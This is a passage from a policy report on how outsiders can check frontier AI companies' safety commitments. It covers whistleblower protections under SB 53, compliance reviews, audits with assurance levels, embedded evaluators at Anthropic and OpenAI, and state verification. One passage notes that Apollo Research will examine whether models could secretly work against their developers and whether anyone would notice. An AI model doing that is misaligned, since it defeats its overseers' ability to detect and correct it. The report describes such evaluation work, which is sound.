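Some failures leave no public trace, and employees may be the only people who can notice them. SB 53 protects some of these employees. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that a company may not retaliate against "covered employees" who report serious dangers, and must offer an anonymous way to report them. If an employee shows that the company probably retaliated, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did.

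The weak point is that the law protects only "covered" employees, those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a filter is off may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility in this way.

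CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

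Both sides could be partly right, if the evaluators needed information that company rules forbade staff to share. Outsiders can't tell, but they could judge a dismissal like this more easily if OpenAI had published a rule on what employees may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

Employees can also be mistaken or have a grudge, so a report from one is most useful when it goes to someone who can check it against the records.

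### Compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outside party does this systematically by checking whether a company followed its own framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework is good enough. When they published their proposal in May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission compliance reviews. The proposal has three versions:

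| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four biggest accounting firms | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in the field |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, logs and technical tests |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Turn it into a few specific checks | Turn it into a full set of checks |
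| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect on the company's plans | None | Some work waits until it complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Auditors call the specific checks *controls*. If a company has promised to keep its safety argument for a model accurate after release, its controls might include naming two people to monitor the argument and meeting about it after each update. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records whether the company carried out each one.

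A reviewer who read only board minutes would almost certainly have missed the eleven-month gap in the bioweapon filters on tools used by Anthropic's contractors. A required monthly test, in which someone sends a forbidden request through every internal tool, would probably have exposed the gap within weeks. Reading only the minutes takes little work, but it could let a company claim credit for an inspection that had little chance of finding anything.

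No single kind of firm is ideal for checking whether AI companies keep their commitments. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance and handle secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand frontier AI but have less experience with compliance checks and confidential information. The more demanding versions of outside review therefore combine different kinds of expertise.

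Companies also reasonably object that reviewers might leak or steal what they see, and that reviews cost money. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That isn't many for two decades, but one stolen set of model weights could do a lot of damage. Companies can reduce this risk by making reviewers read documents in a supervised room and by logging what they open. The cost is harder to avoid, and it falls hardest on smaller companies because some of it is the same whatever the size of the review.

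A reviewer may also be lenient with a big client, or approve compliance with clauses so vague that almost any behaviour satisfies them. Homewood and colleagues suggest addressing vague clauses by having reviewers list the commitments that need more specific wording. That list might be the most useful part of the report if the company published it.

### Audits and how far to trust them

An audit can go beyond the company's own promises. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims, and also to judge its practices against regulations and the best practice in the industry. The auditors would see confidential material, including training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence a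 particular audit deserves:

| Level | How the auditor works | What an outsider can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and looks mainly at one system | The system has the properties the auditor tested, if the company's information was accurate | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The company's practices seem to match its claims, though it could still have hidden something important | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
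| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted across the company's systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

Even the level proposed for the leading companies would therefore not rule out deception, but it could still answer many questions. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's compute records could say how much compute the Superalignment team received, although somebody would still have to decide what the 20% was a share of.

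An audit of an AI company also goes out of date quickly, because the company keeps changing its models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when they change.

The most familiar objection is that the company being audited usually pays the auditor. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and the company collapsed the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after Enron. Several of Brundage's coauthors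 work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from these proposals. That interest doesn't invalidate the proposals, but it is another reason to have an oversight body.

The tests themselves are a more basic limit on outside checks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. An honest auditor could confirm that a company ran its tests properly and still not know how the model will behave in use.

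Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers rather than wait for better tests, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports. The assurance levels could help keep such laws fair to smaller firms, since a state could require the cheaper level for most developers and the more thorough one for the few at the frontier.

### Evaluators inside the company

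Reviewers and auditors mostly see what they think to ask for. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for months with roughly an employee's access, so is more likely to find a problem nobody mentioned. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

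Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) promised less when they signed the White House accord later that month with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NPR, the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep that promise with an ordinary audit, without giving any outsider a desk. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign.

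Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has an obvious interest in keeping a valuable partner happy.

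In the same October post, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

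How much control the companies keep over publication was still in dispute that month. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A right to approve a report is editorial control, so Anthropic's terms for new firms fall short of what Amodei said evaluators should have.

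Redaction can limit the evidence that even a trusted evaluator can publish, as METR's experience in November shows. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a review that began before the September pledge and was separate from the embedded work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

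Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a decent argument, because publishing the method to prove that AI research is speeding up could speed it up further. But readers have to trust METR for the conclusion. This is better than relying on Anthropic alone, since METR has less reason to distort the result and could say how much its findings depended on redacted material.

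OpenAI took longer to bring in outside assessors. In September it published principles for them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, these include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish. Security researchers often give companies such a period, which is reasonable if it is short and fixed. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

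Apollo's terms are probably the clearest. Six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

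The last condition is clever because it makes a refusal public. But the rule also means an employee's warning about something that left no records may never become public. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to, and that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its work will be closer to contract work, though it will publish some of what it learns.

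Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

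Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right about the first phase, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would find it hard to do their job. The programme plausibly does meet the White House accord, the promise OpenAI cited in its announcement. Altman's pledge, as reported, had no deadline, so OpenAI hasn't broken it yet, but that defence will become weaker if later phases are just as narrow.

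American nuclear plants show that giving outsiders the same access as employees can work in a dangerous and secretive industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each plant, and federal rules entitle them to "unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The commission also limits how long they stay at one site, because inspectors who work alongside the same staff for years may stop asking them difficult questions. The main difference from AI companies is that a plant's owner can't choose its inspectors, negotiate their access or edit their reports.

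### How much detail, and how can a government check it?

Governments could also use most of these devices. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, because they know the technology best. In return, public bodies get the power to verify what the companies say.

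The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the first choices California has to make, and expects these choices to affect how the state manages AI risk for years. It warns that rules made too early can entrench policies that don't work, while delay leaves people exposed. Choosing the level of detail involves a similar tradeoff, because a framework that names one biology test may be out of date within a year, but an official can't verify a promise of "appropriate" testing. Keeping the tests in an appendix, separate from the duties, would help with both problems.

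To verify companies' claims, officials need information that the public doesn't have, and California already gets some. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, according to Mondaq. An official could compare this with the company's public system cards and ask about any differences. But the state also needs people who can understand the answers, and according to the Carnegie report, California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The report's list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

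Eight days after the Carnegie report, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that rely less on trust. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), his expert group wants the state to set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. California has also recently passed laws on independent verification organisations and a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The advocacy group ARI (2026) has similarly proposed federal minimum standards for frameworks, with the government checking that companies meet them.

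Of the measures discussed here, only a minimum standard would stop a company from writing a weak promise, keeping it and passing every review. Officials might choose the wrong minimum, or one that only the largest companies can afford to meet. SB 53 spares smaller companies from its strictest duties, and a new standard could do the same, as long as some requirements still applied to a small company with a very dangerous model.

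### Which device fits which dispute

| What people disagree about | Example | What would probably have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a company made a public promise | Access to models before release, after Bletchley | A register in which each company confirms or denies the entry |
| Whether it gave someone a private assurance | Amodei and the frontier | None of these devices |
| What the promise requires | OpenAI's 20% of compute | A sentence saying what the 20% is a share of, and whether it applies every year |
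| Whether a clause applied to a model | GPT-5.3-Codex; Astra's missing tiers | Clearer drafting, and a clause-by-clause statement with each release |
| Whether the company loosened a rule to fit a release | Insider theft and Claude Opus 4 | Advance notice, with a statement of what the old rule required |
| Whether a safeguard was working | Filters missing from contractors' tools | A compliance review that tests controls, or a report from a protected employee |
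| Whether the company spent what it promised | OpenAI's 20% of compute, once the wording is clear | An audit with access to compute records |
| Whether a model was below a danger threshold | o3 and biological weapons | An audit or embedded evaluators, as far as the science of testing allows |
| Whether a company would hold back if its rivals did | The weakened pause pledges | A conditional commitment that names the rivals and who would confirm their compliance |
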